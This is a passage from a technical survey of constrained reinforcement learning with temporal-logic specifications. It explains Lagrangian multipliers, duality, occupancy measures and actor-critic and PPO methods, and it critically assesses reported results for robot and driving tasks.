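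### The Lagrangian and its two players

The combined sum, or Lagrangian, is the return plus a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ times the margin by which the policy meets the constraint:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_R(\pi) + \lambda\,\big(\Pr(\pi \models \varphi) - p\big).$$

This sets up a game in which one player picks the policy to maximize $L$ and the other picks the multiplier to minimize it. If the policy misses the threshold, the margin is negative, so increasing $\lambda$ lowers $L$ without limit. If the policy meets the threshold, $L$ is lowest at $\lambda = 0$, where it equals the return. A policy that maximizes $L$ against the worst multiplier therefore has the highest return among the policies that meet the threshold, so it solves the original constrained problem.

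The game is useful because each player's task is simple. With $\lambda$ fixed, the term $-\lambda p$ is a constant, and the satisfaction probability is the expected value of the end-of-run signal. Finding the best policy is then an ordinary MDP on the augmented state, in which a satisfying run earns an extra $\lambda$ at the end, and any model-free algorithm can train on it. The multiplier needs only an estimate of the satisfaction probability, such as the share of successes in a batch of runs:

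$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big\{0,\ \lambda_k - \eta\,(\text{success rate} - p)\big\}.$$

With a step size $\eta$ of 1 and $p = 0.95$, a batch with 90 successes in 100 runs raises $\lambda$ by 0.05. Dual descent algorithms train the policy almost to completion before each multiplier update. Primal-dual algorithms alternate between small policy updates and small multiplier updates.

### Why the best policy may have to randomise

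Policy A has an expected return of 1 and satisfies the specification with probability 0.5. Policy B has an expected return of 0 and always satisfies the specification. If the specification must be satisfied with probability at least 0.8, A is not allowed and B satisfies it more often than necessary. An agent can earn a higher expected return than B by choosing randomly between the two policies before each run. If it chooses A with probability $w$, it satisfies the specification with probability $1 - 0.5w$, so $w$ can be at most 0.4. The expected return equals $w$, so the best mixture has an expected return of 0.4.

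No multiplier makes the learner choose this mixture. The Lagrangian is $1 - 0.3\lambda$ for A and $0.2\lambda$ for B, so the learner picks A on every run when $\lambda$ is below 2 and B when it is above 2. At exactly 2, A, B and all their mixtures tie at 0.4, so even the right multiplier does not determine the right mixture.

The next table follows the multiplier update with $\eta = 1$, starting from 1.85:

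| Round | Multiplier | Best policy | Margin | Next multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.85 | A | −0.3 | 2.15 |
| 2 | 2.15 | B | 0.2 | 1.95 |
| 3 | 1.95 | A | −0.3 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 2.25 | B | 0.2 | 2.05 |
| 5 | 2.05 | B | 0.2 | 1.85 |

The cycle then repeats. Neither policy solves the problem, but A appears in exactly 40% of rounds, or two out of every five. As long as the multiplier stays bounded and doesn't hit zero, its rises and falls must cancel over time, which happens only when the average satisfaction probability is 0.8. A smaller $\eta$ makes the multiplier's swings smaller, but the policy still switches between A and B.

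Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment of almost the same form in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*. One of two actions earned reward 1 and the other earned constraint value 1. The constraint threshold was 0.7, so the best policy takes the rewarding action 30% of the time. A standard primal-dual method kept oscillating around that policy.

A monitoring task similar to the patrol behaves the same way. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and as much of the rest as possible in the middle area between them. From the middle it can move to either region, and from a region it can stay or return to the middle. Choosing between the two available moves with a fair coin at every step is optimal, and gives each of the three places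 a third of the time. Each region has its own multiplier. If both multipliers are below 1, the learner returns to the middle whenever it can and spends half its time there. If one is above 1 and larger than the other, the learner stays in that region for good. If both equal 1, all policies score the same.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give the policy the current multipliers as an input and have the robot keep updating them after training, while it works. Each multiplier records how far the robot has fallen behind on its required time in one region, and a large enough deficit sends the robot there. They prove that the long-run time shares meet the requirements with probability 1. In a simulation with four regions that needed 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the robot's time, all 100 test runs of 200,000 steps met the requirements. If a designer applied this method to a satisfaction probability, the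 multiplier would change between runs, and the robot would alternate between policies like A and B. The share of successful runs would be right over a long series, but half the runs under A would still fail.

A randomised policy still needs memory. *Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning in MDPs via Switching Policies* (Xuan and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which a robot should reach a goal as often as possible while reaching a checkpoint with probability at least 0.9. In half the runs, the robot starts where it can keep trying for the checkpoint until it succeeds and then go to the goal. It achieves both with certainty if it remembers whether it has reached the checkpoint. In the other half, it starts where it can reach only one of the two, and the best policy chooses the goal with probability 0.2 and the checkpoint with probability 0.8. Overall, the robot reaches the checkpoint with probability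 0.9 and the goal with probability 0.6. The augmented state supplies the memory, and randomisation is needed only where the two aims conflict. Xuan and Wang calculate such policies from known transition probabilities, so their method is planning rather than learning.

### Occupancy measures

The constrained problem looks hard when written in terms of the policy, because the probability of a run multiplies together action probabilities from many steps. A change of variables makes it linear. The occupancy measure $q_h(s,a)$ is the probability that the agent is in augmented state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $h$. The expected return is then a weighted sum of these numbers,

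$$J_R = \sum_{h,s,a} q_h(s,a)\,R(s,a),$$

and the satisfaction probability is the sum of the last step's entries over the states that record a success. A set of numbers is a valid occupancy measure if none is negative, the first step matches the starting state, and probability is conserved from one step to the next:

$$\sum_{a} q_{h+1}(s',a) = \sum_{s,a} q_h(s,a)\,P(s' \mid s,a).$$

The objective, the threshold and these conditions are all linear in $q$. With finitely many states and actions, the whole problem is therefore a linear program. The policy comes back by division:

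$$\pi_h(a \mid s) = \frac{q_h(s,a)}{\sum_b q_h(s,b)}.$$

Because the conditions are linear, the average of two valid occupancy measures is also valid. Some single policy that randomises during the run therefore has the same expected return and satisfaction probability as choosing A or B at random before each run. Finding that policy requires averaging occupancy measures, not action probabilities. Suppose A reaches a certain junction on every run and turns left there, while B reaches it on a third of its runs and turns right. If we choose A for 40% of runs and B for 60%, the robot turns left at the junction on 40% of all runs and right on 20%. The single policy must therefore turn left there with probability 2/3. Averaging the action probabilities would give 0.4, and the robot would turn left on only 24% of runs.

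### Why there is no duality gap

Training with a multiplier solves the game in reverse order. It finds the best policy for each $\lambda$ and then looks for the $\lambda$ that makes the result smallest. The best Lagrangian value for a given $\lambda$,

$$d(\lambda) = \max_\pi L(\pi,\lambda),$$

is never below the best feasible return, because the best feasible policy has a margin of at least zero. The difference between the lowest value of $d$ and the best feasible return is the duality gap. If it were positive, no multiplier would lead to the right answer.

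In the example with A and B, $d(\lambda)$ is 1 at $\lambda = 0$, 0.7 at 1, 0.4 at 2 and 0.6 at 3. Its minimum of 0.4 equals the return of the best mixture, so the gap is zero. If the agent could not mix A and B, the best feasible return would be 0 and the gap would be 0.4.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves the general result for continuous states and actions. The result requires bounded rewards and Slater's condition, which is that at least one policy meets every constraint with some margin. The proof considers how the best return changes with the threshold. If one policy is best at a threshold of 0.7 and another at 0.9, an even mixture of the two is feasible at 0.8 and earns the average of their returns. The curve of best returns is therefore concave, which is enough to make the duality gap zero.

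On the same curve, the best return with A and B at a threshold $p$ between 0.5 and 1 is $2 - 2p$, so raising the threshold by one percentage point lowers the best return by 0.02. The right multiplier, 2, is the rate at which return falls as the threshold rises, so an operator can use a well-trained multiplier to estimate how much return would be lost under a stricter requirement.

If some policy has return $J$ and exceeds the threshold by $m$, the best multiplier is at most $(J^* - J)/m$, where $J^*$ is the best feasible return. An algorithm can therefore search a limited interval. For Policy B, the bound is $(0.4 - 0)/0.2 = 2$, which in this case equals the best multiplier. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) proves that the gap is zero and proves an explicit upper limit on the multiplier, even when the agent cannot see the full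 state.

The duality gap can reappear if the requirement must hold under the worst of several possible transition models, for example over a range of friction values. This is because a policy has a different occupancy measure under each model, and the worst case over them is not linear. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example with a positive gap, which disappears when the models coincide.

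### A model-free algorithm with a guarantee

Kalagarla and colleagues turned this theory into a learning algorithm for bounded STL formulas. They minimise a cost $C$ instead of maximising a return, so their Lagrangian adds $\lambda$ times the shortfall $p - \Pr(\pi \models \varphi)$. The designer sets an upper limit $B$ on the multiplier, which starts at $B/2$. Each round has three steps:

1. Train a policy with Q-learning on the ordinary costs, with a bonus of $\lambda$ at the end of every satisfying run.
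2. Run that policy 5,000 times and count how often it takes each action in each augmented state at each step. This gives an estimated occupancy measure.
3. Calculate the shortfall $g$ from the estimate and update the multiplier:

$$\lambda \leftarrow B\,\frac{\lambda e^{\eta g}}{\lambda e^{\eta g} + (B - \lambda)}.$$

The update keeps $\lambda$ between 0 and $B$. With $B = 10$ and $\eta = 1$, a shortfall of 0.3 raises $\lambda$ from 5 to 5.74. After the last round, the algorithm averages the estimated occupancy measures and converts the average into one randomised policy using the division above.

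The guarantee depends on the update being "no-regret", meaning that over many rounds it does almost as well as the best fixed multiplier would have done against the same policies. Let $C^*$ be the lowest feasible cost. In every round, the trained policy's Lagrangian is at most about $C^*$, because the best feasible policy was also available. The no-regret property then implies that the averaged policy's Lagrangian is at most about $C^*$ for every fixed multiplier from 0 to $B$. When the multiplier is 0, the Lagrangian is just the cost, so the averaged policy's cost is at most about $C^*$. When the multiplier is $B$, the Lagrangian is the cost plus $B$ times the shortfall, so the shortfall is at most about $C^*/B$.

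In the task where the robot had to reach a corner and stay there with probability 0.9, $C^*$ is 7.494. By this argument, limiting the shortfall to 0.01 requires a $B$ of about 750. But a large $B$ magnifies estimation errors. With 5,000 runs, an estimate near 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.0042, and multiplying this by 750 gives about 3.2, more than 40% of $C^*$. The proof assumes worst-case errors, whereas random errors partly cancel over many rounds. The theorem shows that the method can be as accurate as desired with enough computation, but it gives little indication of how accurate a practical run will be.

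In the two grid tasks described earlier, every measured satisfaction rate came within 0.003 of its threshold. The cost of the reach-and-stay policies was 6.9% above the optimum at a threshold of 0.5 and 1.3% above it at 0.9. The patrol policy's cost was 2.0% above the optimum.

The larger excess cost at the 0.5 threshold probably comes mostly from imperfect training or estimation, rather than from the policy satisfying the requirement more often than necessary. The lowest cost rises by 1.613 between the two thresholds, or about 0.04 per percentage point of satisfaction probability. Even if the policy's true satisfaction probability were a full percentage point above 0.5, that would explain only a tenth of the excess.

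Both problems are small. The reach-and-stay task has 36 cells, three flag values and three values of the outcome variable, for 324 augmented states. The patrol has 16 cells, two flags with four values each and the same three outcome values, for 768. With nine actions and 16 time steps, the patrol's occupancy table has 110,592 entries, and every round requires a full run of Q-learning. Kalagarla and colleagues report one result per setting and don't show how results vary across repeated training runs.

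### What neural-network policies lose

The averaging step relied on a table, which a neural network replaces. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues point out that the theory averages policies, not their parameters. A network built by averaging the weights of two others need not behave like any mixture of the two. One alternative is to store the network from every round and draw one at random before each run. Lu and colleagues object to the memory this takes. They also object that the constraint holds only on average over the draw, so the network in use may violate it badly.

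The gap is also only approximately zero when a network represents the policy. Paternain and colleagues show that if the network can match every policy's action probabilities to within a total error of $\epsilon$ in each state, the loss is at most proportional to $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With signals no larger than 1, a multiplier of 2 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is $300\epsilon$, while the return can reach 100. An $\epsilon$ of 0.01 could therefore reduce the return by 3 points.

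Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that many networks do not meet that condition, because they output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a normal distribution. If the best policy passes an obstacle on the left 40% of the time and on the right the rest of the time, a single normal distribution over steering angles cannot reproduce that policy, because it would put much of its probability on the angles in between.

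Imperfect training adds another error. Paternain and colleagues tested an agent that had to avoid an unsafe bridge with 99% probability. When they computed the exact best policy for each multiplier, the gap effectively vanished. When they took only one policy-gradient step per multiplier update, the gap shrank more slowly. Merging neighbouring cells into one input widened the gap, and with the coarsest merging the agent never learned a successful policy.

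### Making the last policy usable

Researchers have looked for methods whose final policy is good by itself. A common one adds an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability over actions. Treat A and B as two actions at the start of a run, and give the bonus a weight $\tau$. The best probability of choosing A is then

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(1 - 0.5\lambda)/\tau}},$$

which falls smoothly as $\lambda$ rises instead of jumping from 1 to 0 at $\lambda = 2$. With $\tau = 0.1$, $w$ equals 0.4 at $\lambda = 2.08$. The multiplier can settle there, because the success rate is then exactly 0.8. In longer problems the bonus usually moves the solution slightly away from the best return.

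*Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) found this trade-off in a simulation. The last policy of an ordinary primal-dual method violated the constraint. A regularised version satisfied it but had a slightly lower reward. An "optimistic" version, which anticipates the next gradient, satisfied it with almost no oscillation and no loss of reward.

Most proofs of this kind assume that a run can start in any state, which is not true of temporal-logic problems because every run starts with its memory in the same initial condition. In 2026, Lu and colleagues gave a proof that does not need this assumption. Their method makes one policy update per multiplier update, and the number of gradient evaluations it needs to bring the error below $\epsilon$ grows as $1/\epsilon^{3.5}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving the error takes about 11 times the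 work. An earlier method for runs of fixed length, which match bounded STL, had a bound of $1/\epsilon^{10}$, so halving the error took about 1,000 times the work. The new proof covers tabular policies and policies built on linear features, with discounted constraints. The experiments used environments of 21 and 25 states without temporal logic. Deep actor-critic methods use the same multiplier update but have no such guarantee.

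### Later guarantees for temporal-logic constraints

Lin, Yüksel and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Policy-Switching*, replaced the multiplier with an explicit coin toss. Before each run, the agent chooses between a fixed policy designed to satisfy the formula and a policy that learns to collect reward. It keeps a cautious estimate of the fixed policy's success rate, using the lower end of a 99% confidence interval, and chooses that policy with probability

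$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{p}{\text{lower estimate}}\right).$$

After 196 successes in 200 runs, the lower estimate is about 0.935. With $p = 0.8$, the agent then uses the fixed policy on 86% of runs. The threshold holds with high confidence throughout training, including on the first run. A learned multiplier cannot guarantee this. But the designer must know which next states are possible after each action and which are very likely, so the method is not fully model-free. Also, the agent makes a new estimate after every run of the fixed policy, and the confidence level applies to each estimate separately.

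The formula is conservative because it treats every run of the reward policy as a failure. If B were the fixed policy and A the reward policy, the agent would use B on at least 80% of runs instead of 60%. It would earn at most 0.2 instead of 0.4, with a satisfaction probability of at least 0.9. Even so, on an 8-by-8 grid with a pickup and delivery task, the success rate followed the chosen threshold more closely than with an earlier method, and the agent collected more reward.

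*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez et al., 2025) solves the priority problem, which puts satisfaction first and return second, for infinite runs. The agent normally collects its ordinary reward. At each step, with a small probability $\beta$, it enters a second mode, in which it is penalized until the automaton makes an accepting transition. Rare interruptions are enough because the formula requires only that accepting transitions keep occurring forever. If $\beta$ is small enough and the penalty for leaving this mode early is large enough, the best policy provably satisfies the formula with the highest possible probability and has an average reward as close to the optimum as desired. In seven test problems with up to 28 environment states, the learned policies satisfied the formula with probability 1, and their average rewards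 were within about 0.1 of the optimum.

The method covers only formulas that no finite stretch of behaviour can violate. "Visit A and B infinitely often" qualifies, but "never enter C" does not. The main proofs assume that the agent can reach any state from any other, though Kazemi and colleagues extend their results to some environments where it cannot. Under the main assumption, the highest attainable satisfaction probability is always 0 or 1, so a threshold such as 0.8 serves no purpose.

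*Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (2023) also combines such formulas with a reward and gives a convergent model-free algorithm. Shao and Kwiatkowska's *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees* (2023) guarantees the highest satisfaction probability but has no separate return. Without a return to trade off against satisfaction, the policy need not randomise, so *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* looks for a deterministic one. None of these later methods replaces Kalagarla and colleagues' algorithm for its original problem of minimising cost subject to a chosen satisfaction probability, with no knowledge of the transitions.

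## Actor-critic and PPO algorithms for continuous control

Kalagarla and colleagues' guarantee depends on a table with an entry for every augmented state and action. A wheeled robot's position, heading and speed vary continuously, so no table can list them all. Actor-critic algorithms use neural networks instead. The actor network is the policy, and the critic network estimates the return that will follow an action, so the actor can learn from single steps before a run ends.

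To handle a constraint, designers usually add a second critic for the specification and a multiplier that sets its weight relative to the reward critic. A single critic that estimated the weighted sum would be out of date whenever the multiplier changed, so Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) keep the critics separate in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*.

### Soft actor-critic for STL, update by update

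Ikemoto and Ushio based their 2022 method on soft actor-critic (SAC), which rewards the policy for its return and for the randomness of its actions. Their simulated robot chooses a speed and a turning rate, each between −1 and 1. At every step it incurs a penalty for fuel use, equal to the sum of the squares of these two values, and a further penalty if it is outside its working area. The actor takes the robot's state and flags as input and outputs the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution for each action.

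The agent stores each step in a replay buffer as a state $z$, an action $a$, a reward $r$, an STL reward $s$ and the next state $z'$. It then draws 64 stored steps at random and makes five updates:

1. **Reward critic.** The estimate $Q_r(z,a)$ moves towards $r+\gamma\,[Q_r^-(z',a')-\alpha\log\pi(a'\mid z')]$, where $a'$ is a new action from the actor. $Q_r^-$ is a copy of the critic that changes slowly, which keeps the target steady. The logarithm is the bonus for randomness, and $\alpha$ is its weight.
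2. **STL critic.** The estimate $Q_s(z,a)$ moves towards $s+\gamma\,Q_s^-(z',a')$. For an "always" formula, $s$ is the exponential reward, which is −1 when the recent window fails and almost 0 otherwise.
3. **Actor.** The actor reduces $\alpha\log\pi(a\mid z)-[Q_r(z,a)+\lambda Q_s(z,a)]$. Its action is the mean plus the standard deviation times a random number, so the gradient can pass from the critics through the action into the actor.
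4. **Randomness.** The weight $\alpha$ rises when the actor's entropy, a measure of how random its actions are, falls below a target. Otherwise it falls.
5. **Multiplier.** The multiplier $\lambda$ follows the STL critic's estimate at the start of a run:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\ \lambda-\eta\,[Q_s(z_0,a_0)-l_{STL}]\}.$$

Suppose that in the third update $\lambda$ is 2 and an action lowers the expected return by 0.3 but raises the expected STL score by 0.2. Its net value is 0.1, so the actor becomes more likely to choose it. If $\lambda$ were 1, the net value would be −0.1.

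The multiplier step uses the critic's prediction instead of a count of successful runs, so the agent can adjust $\lambda$ at every step without extra test runs, but errors in the critic distort these updates. Ikemoto and Ushio apply the step with Adam, an optimiser that rescales gradients, so each update changes $\lambda$ by roughly the learning rate of 0.00001, however badly the policy misses the threshold. $\lambda$ starts at 1 and can reach at most about 7 over the full 600,000 training steps.

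### Pre-training on the specification alone

Early in training no window satisfies the formula, so every step brings the same STL reward and the STL critic assigns all actions about the same value. A larger multiplier does not help the actor choose between them. Fuel use gives immediate feedback that favours standing still.

Ikemoto and Ushio therefore split training into two phases. In the first, the actor minimises $\alpha\log\pi(a\mid z)-Q_s(z,a)$ without using the reward critic, which keeps learning while the multiplier stays fixed. In the second, the actor uses both critics and the multiplier begins to change. The switch can temporarily destabilise training because the actor's objective changes abruptly. The STL critic's estimates also need time to adjust, because the entropy bonus moves from the STL critic to the reward critic. Ikemoto and Ushio suggest changing the objective gradually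 if the switch causes problems.

The experiments compared training without pre-training to training with 300,000 steps of pre-training, using 600,000 total steps and ten random seeds for each. In the recurrence task, the 99-step patrol between two regions, the STL score without pre-training took a long time to approach its threshold of −40. The multiplier grew until the STL term dominated the actor's objective, and the return fell gradually as the score rose. With pre-training, the score reached the threshold fairly quickly, and the robot then improved its fuel use.

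In the stabilisation task, the robot had to begin a stay in either region by step 450. Without pre-training, the score stayed far below its threshold of 35, while the return remained above −20. With pre-training, the score came close to 35.

Random movement was unlikely to produce a first success in this task. Once the actor's entropy has fallen to its target, each action varies with a standard deviation of about 0.09. This variation and the simulated motion noise together move an otherwise stationary robot about 0.3 units in 450 steps, but the nearest region is at least 1 unit from any starting point.

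The replay buffer holds only the latest 100,000 steps, so none of the pre-training data remains 100,000 steps into the second phase. Any lasting benefit must come from the trained networks and from the successful runs that the pre-trained policy continues to produce.

### Why DDPG failed

Ikemoto and Ushio added their multiplier to two other actor-critic algorithms and ran them on the recurrence task. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) has an actor that outputs a single action, and the agent adds random noise to that action for exploration. Twin delayed DDPG (TD3) adds a second copy of each critic and uses the lower of the two estimates as its target, a technique called clipped double Q-learning. SAC also uses two copies. After pre-training, all three algorithms improved their return. TD3 and SAC also kept the STL score above the threshold, but DDPG's score stayed far below it.

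The likely cause is that a single critic overestimates. Suppose two actions are both worth −40, and the critic's estimate for each is independently 5 too high or 5 too low with equal probability. If the actor picks the action with the higher estimate, that estimate averages −37.5. The next target includes this overestimate, so the error builds up. With $\gamma=0.99$, an excess of 0.1 in every target eventually adds 10 points. A policy with a true score of −45 then appears to score −35, and the multiplier falls even though the policy misses the threshold of −40. Taking the lower of two critics' estimates tends to underestimate instead, which keeps the multiplier up.

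TD3 also differs from DDPG in other ways, including less frequent actor updates. Ikemoto and Ushio therefore ran SAC with only the second critic copies removed. The STL score approached the threshold during pre-training, then deteriorated during the second phase. This is good evidence that the second copies matter. It doesn't show whether the overestimates harmed training through the actor, the multiplier or both, because Ikemoto and Ushio did not plot the multiplier for these runs.

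They expected difficulty with high-dimensional systems, where successful runs are harder to find. Meng and colleagues later trained a four-legged robot with a 29-dimensional state, but they used timed subgoals and fixed reward weights instead of a multiplier. *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) keeps SAC but changes the reward. It turns the formula into a tube, a region of the state space whose boundaries move over time, and rewards the agent based on its position relative to those boundaries. The policy then needs the current time but no record of past states.

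### PPO with automaton monitors

SAC needs fewer new runs than PPO because it reuses old data, whereas PPO trains on runs from its latest policy and then discards them. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) describes constrained SAC as more sample-efficient than constrained PPO, but with biased value estimates and less steady updates.

PPO starts from advantages. The advantage $A_t$ of an action is how much better its expected return is than the policy's average in that state. Let $k_t$ be the probability of the action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. PPO maximises

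$$\mathbb{E}_t\big[\min\big(k_tA_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(k_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)\big],$$

where "clip" limits $k_t$ to the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$. With $\epsilon=0.2$, raising a good action's probability from 0.30 to 0.36 improves the objective, but raising it further gains nothing. This discourages large changes based on a single batch of runs.

*Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* introduced PPO-LTL in 2026. An automaton monitors each rule and issues costs, as described earlier, and the current automaton state is one of the policy's inputs. The algorithm estimates an advantage $\hat A_r$ for reward and a cost advantage $\hat A_c^{(k)}$ for each rule $k$, then combines them:

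$$\hat A_{\text{mix}}=\hat A_r-\sum_k\lambda_k\hat A_c^{(k)}.$$

Suppose driving into a narrow gap has a reward advantage of 0.5 and a collision-cost advantage of 0.2. With a multiplier of 1, the mixed advantage is 0.3, so PPO makes the manoeuvre more likely. Raising the multiplier to 5 lowers the mixed advantage to −0.5, and PPO then makes the manoeuvre less likely.

After each policy update, each rule's multiplier rises if the measured cost is over that rule's budget and falls if it is under, with step size $\eta_\lambda$.

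The extra computation is small. Training took 4% longer than plain PPO in one test environment and 1% longer in the other.

### What the convergence theorem guarantees

The paper proves a theorem about a simplified version of the algorithm with one multiplier for the weighted total cost, limited to a range from 0 to $\Lambda$. It measures how close training comes to a stationary point, where exact gradient steps would change neither the policy nor the multiplier. Let $\mathcal G$ be the change that an exact gradient step would make to the policy's parameters, divided by the step size $\eta_\theta$, and let $\mathcal H$ be the same quantity for the multiplier. After $T$ updates, the average size of $\mathcal G$ is at most

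$$\frac{\text{constant}}{\sqrt{\eta_\theta T}}+O\Big(\sqrt{\sigma^2+a^2+\eta_\theta}\Big)+O\Big((G_{\max}^2+\sigma^2+a^2)^{1/4}\Big).$$

Only the first term shrinks with training, and halving it takes four times as many updates. The random error $\sigma$ comes from sampling, and the bias $a$ comes from PPO's clipping and its use of small batches. Larger batches reduce the sampling error, and smaller steps reduce the $\eta_\theta$ term. Neither change removes $G_{\max}$, because it is the largest gradient anywhere in the parameter space.

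The bound on $\mathcal H$ has a similar form. Its terms that do not vanish include the noise and bias in the cost estimate, $G_{\max}^2/\eta_\lambda$, and $U_{\max}$, the largest amount by which any policy can miss the budget. By definition, $\mathcal H$ cannot exceed $U_{\max}$ even without training, so a bound of about that size gives little reason to expect the policy to meet its budget.

Reaching a stationary point would not guarantee that the policy satisfies the constraint either. If the multiplier has reached its upper limit $\Lambda$ and the cost is still too high, the next update leaves the multiplier at $\Lambda$. In that case $\mathcal H$ is zero even though the policy violates the constraint. The paper concludes that PPO-LTL reliably converges to the neighbourhood of a stationary point, but the theorem allows that neighbourhood to be very wide.

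### PPO-LTL's driving results

In the CARLA driving experiments, each policy trained for 100,000 steps. In the table, the figures after "±" are standard deviations, and "PPO-Lagrangian" is a version with a multiplier but without the LTL monitors. The last two rows are variants of PPO-LTL:

| Method | Collision rate | Share of route completed | Collisions | Episode length (steps) | Final multiplier |
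|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.262 ± 0.115 | 0.013 ± 0.008 | 8.0 | 4,030 | none |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.233 ± 0.089 | 0.077 ± 0.051 | 103.0 | 6,616 | 0.01 |
| PPO-LTL, budget 0.02 | 0.143 ± 0.110 | 0.077 ± 0.107 | 154.3 | 703 | 0.03 |
| PPO-LTL, budget 0.1 | 0.170 ± 0.148 | 0.236 ± 0.037 | 10.0 | 4,859 | 0.00 |
| No collision rule | 0.159 ± 0.027 | 0.009 ± 0.003 | 11.0 | 4,123 | 0.00 |
| Collision rule only, "loose" setting | 0.193 ± 0.081 | 0.269 ± 0.297 | 9.3 | 9,531 | 0.00 |

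The paper highlights the fall in the collision rate from 0.262 to 0.143, a difference of 0.119 with a standard error of about 0.09. With three seeds each, two equally good algorithms would differ by at least this much about one time in four.

The collision rate (the share of steps with a collision) is also hard to reconcile with the other columns. Dividing the average number of collisions by the average episode length gives about 0.002 for PPO and 0.22 for PPO-LTL with the tighter budget, which reverses the ranking. An average of ratios can differ from a ratio of averages, but the paper doesn't explain such a large discrepancy.

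The route results are clearer. With the looser budget, PPO-LTL completed 24% of the route and PPO completed 1%, a gap far larger than the spread between seeds. But no method learned to drive most of the route, so the experiment compares policies early in training.

The constraint may not have caused the improvement. With the looser budget, the multiplier ended near zero, as expected in theory when the cost is within budget (the reported cost was 0.08, and the limit was 0.1). With a multiplier this small, the mixed advantage is almost the same as PPO's own, so the constraint was hardly affecting the policy by the end of training. It may have had more influence earlier, and including the automaton state in the policy's inputs may also have helped.

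With the tighter budget of 0.02, the reported cost was 0.25, yet the multiplier ended at only 0.03. If the cost and budget are on the same scale, training stopped long before the multiplier had corrected the violation. With a budget of 0.05, the final multiplier was much larger, at 0.71, but the collision rate was still slightly higher than PPO's.

Removing rules did not identify the cause either. Without the collision rule, the collision rate was 0.159, close to the best result, although the car covered little distance. The paper also tested four variants with only a collision rule and no temporal logic, and their collision rates ranged from 0.193 to 0.346. The variant in the table completed 27% of the route on average, more than any version of PPO-LTL with the full set of rules. The standard deviation across seeds was larger than the average, which suggests that the car did well with at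 least one seed and barely moved with at least one other. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that the combination of LTL rules is essential for balanced driving.

The second environment, ZonesEnv, has a simpler robot that must visit and avoid coloured areas in the right order. After 200,000 steps, the two main versions of PPO-LTL hit walls at rates of 4.3% and 4.7%, compared with 3.7% for PPO. Standard deviations of 2 to 3.5 percentage points make the difference inconclusive. At two other budget settings, the rates were 6.7% and 5.7%. In line with theory, the final multiplier fell as the budget rose, from 0.0072 at a budget of 0.03 to 0.0002 at 0.10, but all of these multipliers are tiny.

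Wall hits are also a poor test of the method, because the environment penalises them through the reward and assigns costs only to LTL violations. The paper reports an LTL cost of 56.98 for PPO-Lagrangian but not for PPO or PPO-LTL, so the ZonesEnv results don't show whether PPO-LTL followed the temporal rules more often than the alternatives.

### PID control of the multiplier

The usual multiplier update adds up past violations, which control engineers call integral control. The multiplier therefore reacts late. It is still low when the cost first crosses the limit, and the accumulated violations keep it high when the cost returns to the limit. The cost can then swing repeatedly above and below the limit.

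Stooke and colleagues add two faster responses. With $\Delta=J_C-d$ as the current violation, their rule is

$$I\leftarrow\max\{0,\ I+\Delta\},\qquad \lambda=\max\{0,\ K_P\Delta+K_I I+K_D\max(0,\,J_C-J_C^{\text{prev}})\}.$$

The proportional term, weighted by $K_P$, responds to the current violation. The derivative term, weighted by $K_D$, responds to a rising cost before it reaches the limit. Together with the integral term they form a PID controller. The next table applies both rules to an invented sequence of costs with a limit of 25, starting from a cost of 25 and with all weights at 0.1:

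| Cost | Multiplier, integral only | Multiplier, PID |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 1 | 3 |
| 45 | 3 | 6 |
| 35 | 4 | 5 |
| 25 | 4 | 4 |
| 15 | 3 | 2 |

The PID multiplier is highest when the cost is highest. The ordinary one continues to rise after the cost has started to fall.

Stooke and colleagues also divide the policy's objective by $1+\lambda$, so that a large multiplier gives the cost more relative weight without making the update much larger. In Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, the proportional term damped the swings in cost and made the results less sensitive to $K_I$. A high $K_I$ alone could also remove the swings, but it drove the multiplier from one extreme to the other and reduced returns.

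Later evidence is mixed. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between PID and ordinary multipliers, even after considerable tuning. *CSPO* (2026) notes that PID control adds settings to tune.

Researchers are still changing the rule for updating the multiplier $\lambda$. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them, and shows that the ordinary and PID rules are special cases of it. In *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) address the problem that, for a fixed policy, the Lagrangian is linear in $\lambda$, so the exact best multiplier is always zero or the maximum allowed. Their method finds intermediate values by numerical search and met the average cost budget in all six test settings.

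PID multipliers have also worked with temporal logic. In *Learning to Obey Traffic Rules using Constrained Policy Optimization*, Wang, Pillmayer and Althoff trained PPO on recorded German motorway traffic. They wrote three rules in metric temporal logic, which adds time limits to LTL, and used operators that refer to the past. One rule requires a safe distance from the car ahead unless that car has recently cut in. The agent receives a cost of 1 at every step that breaks any rule, and the limit on the cost return is 7.5.

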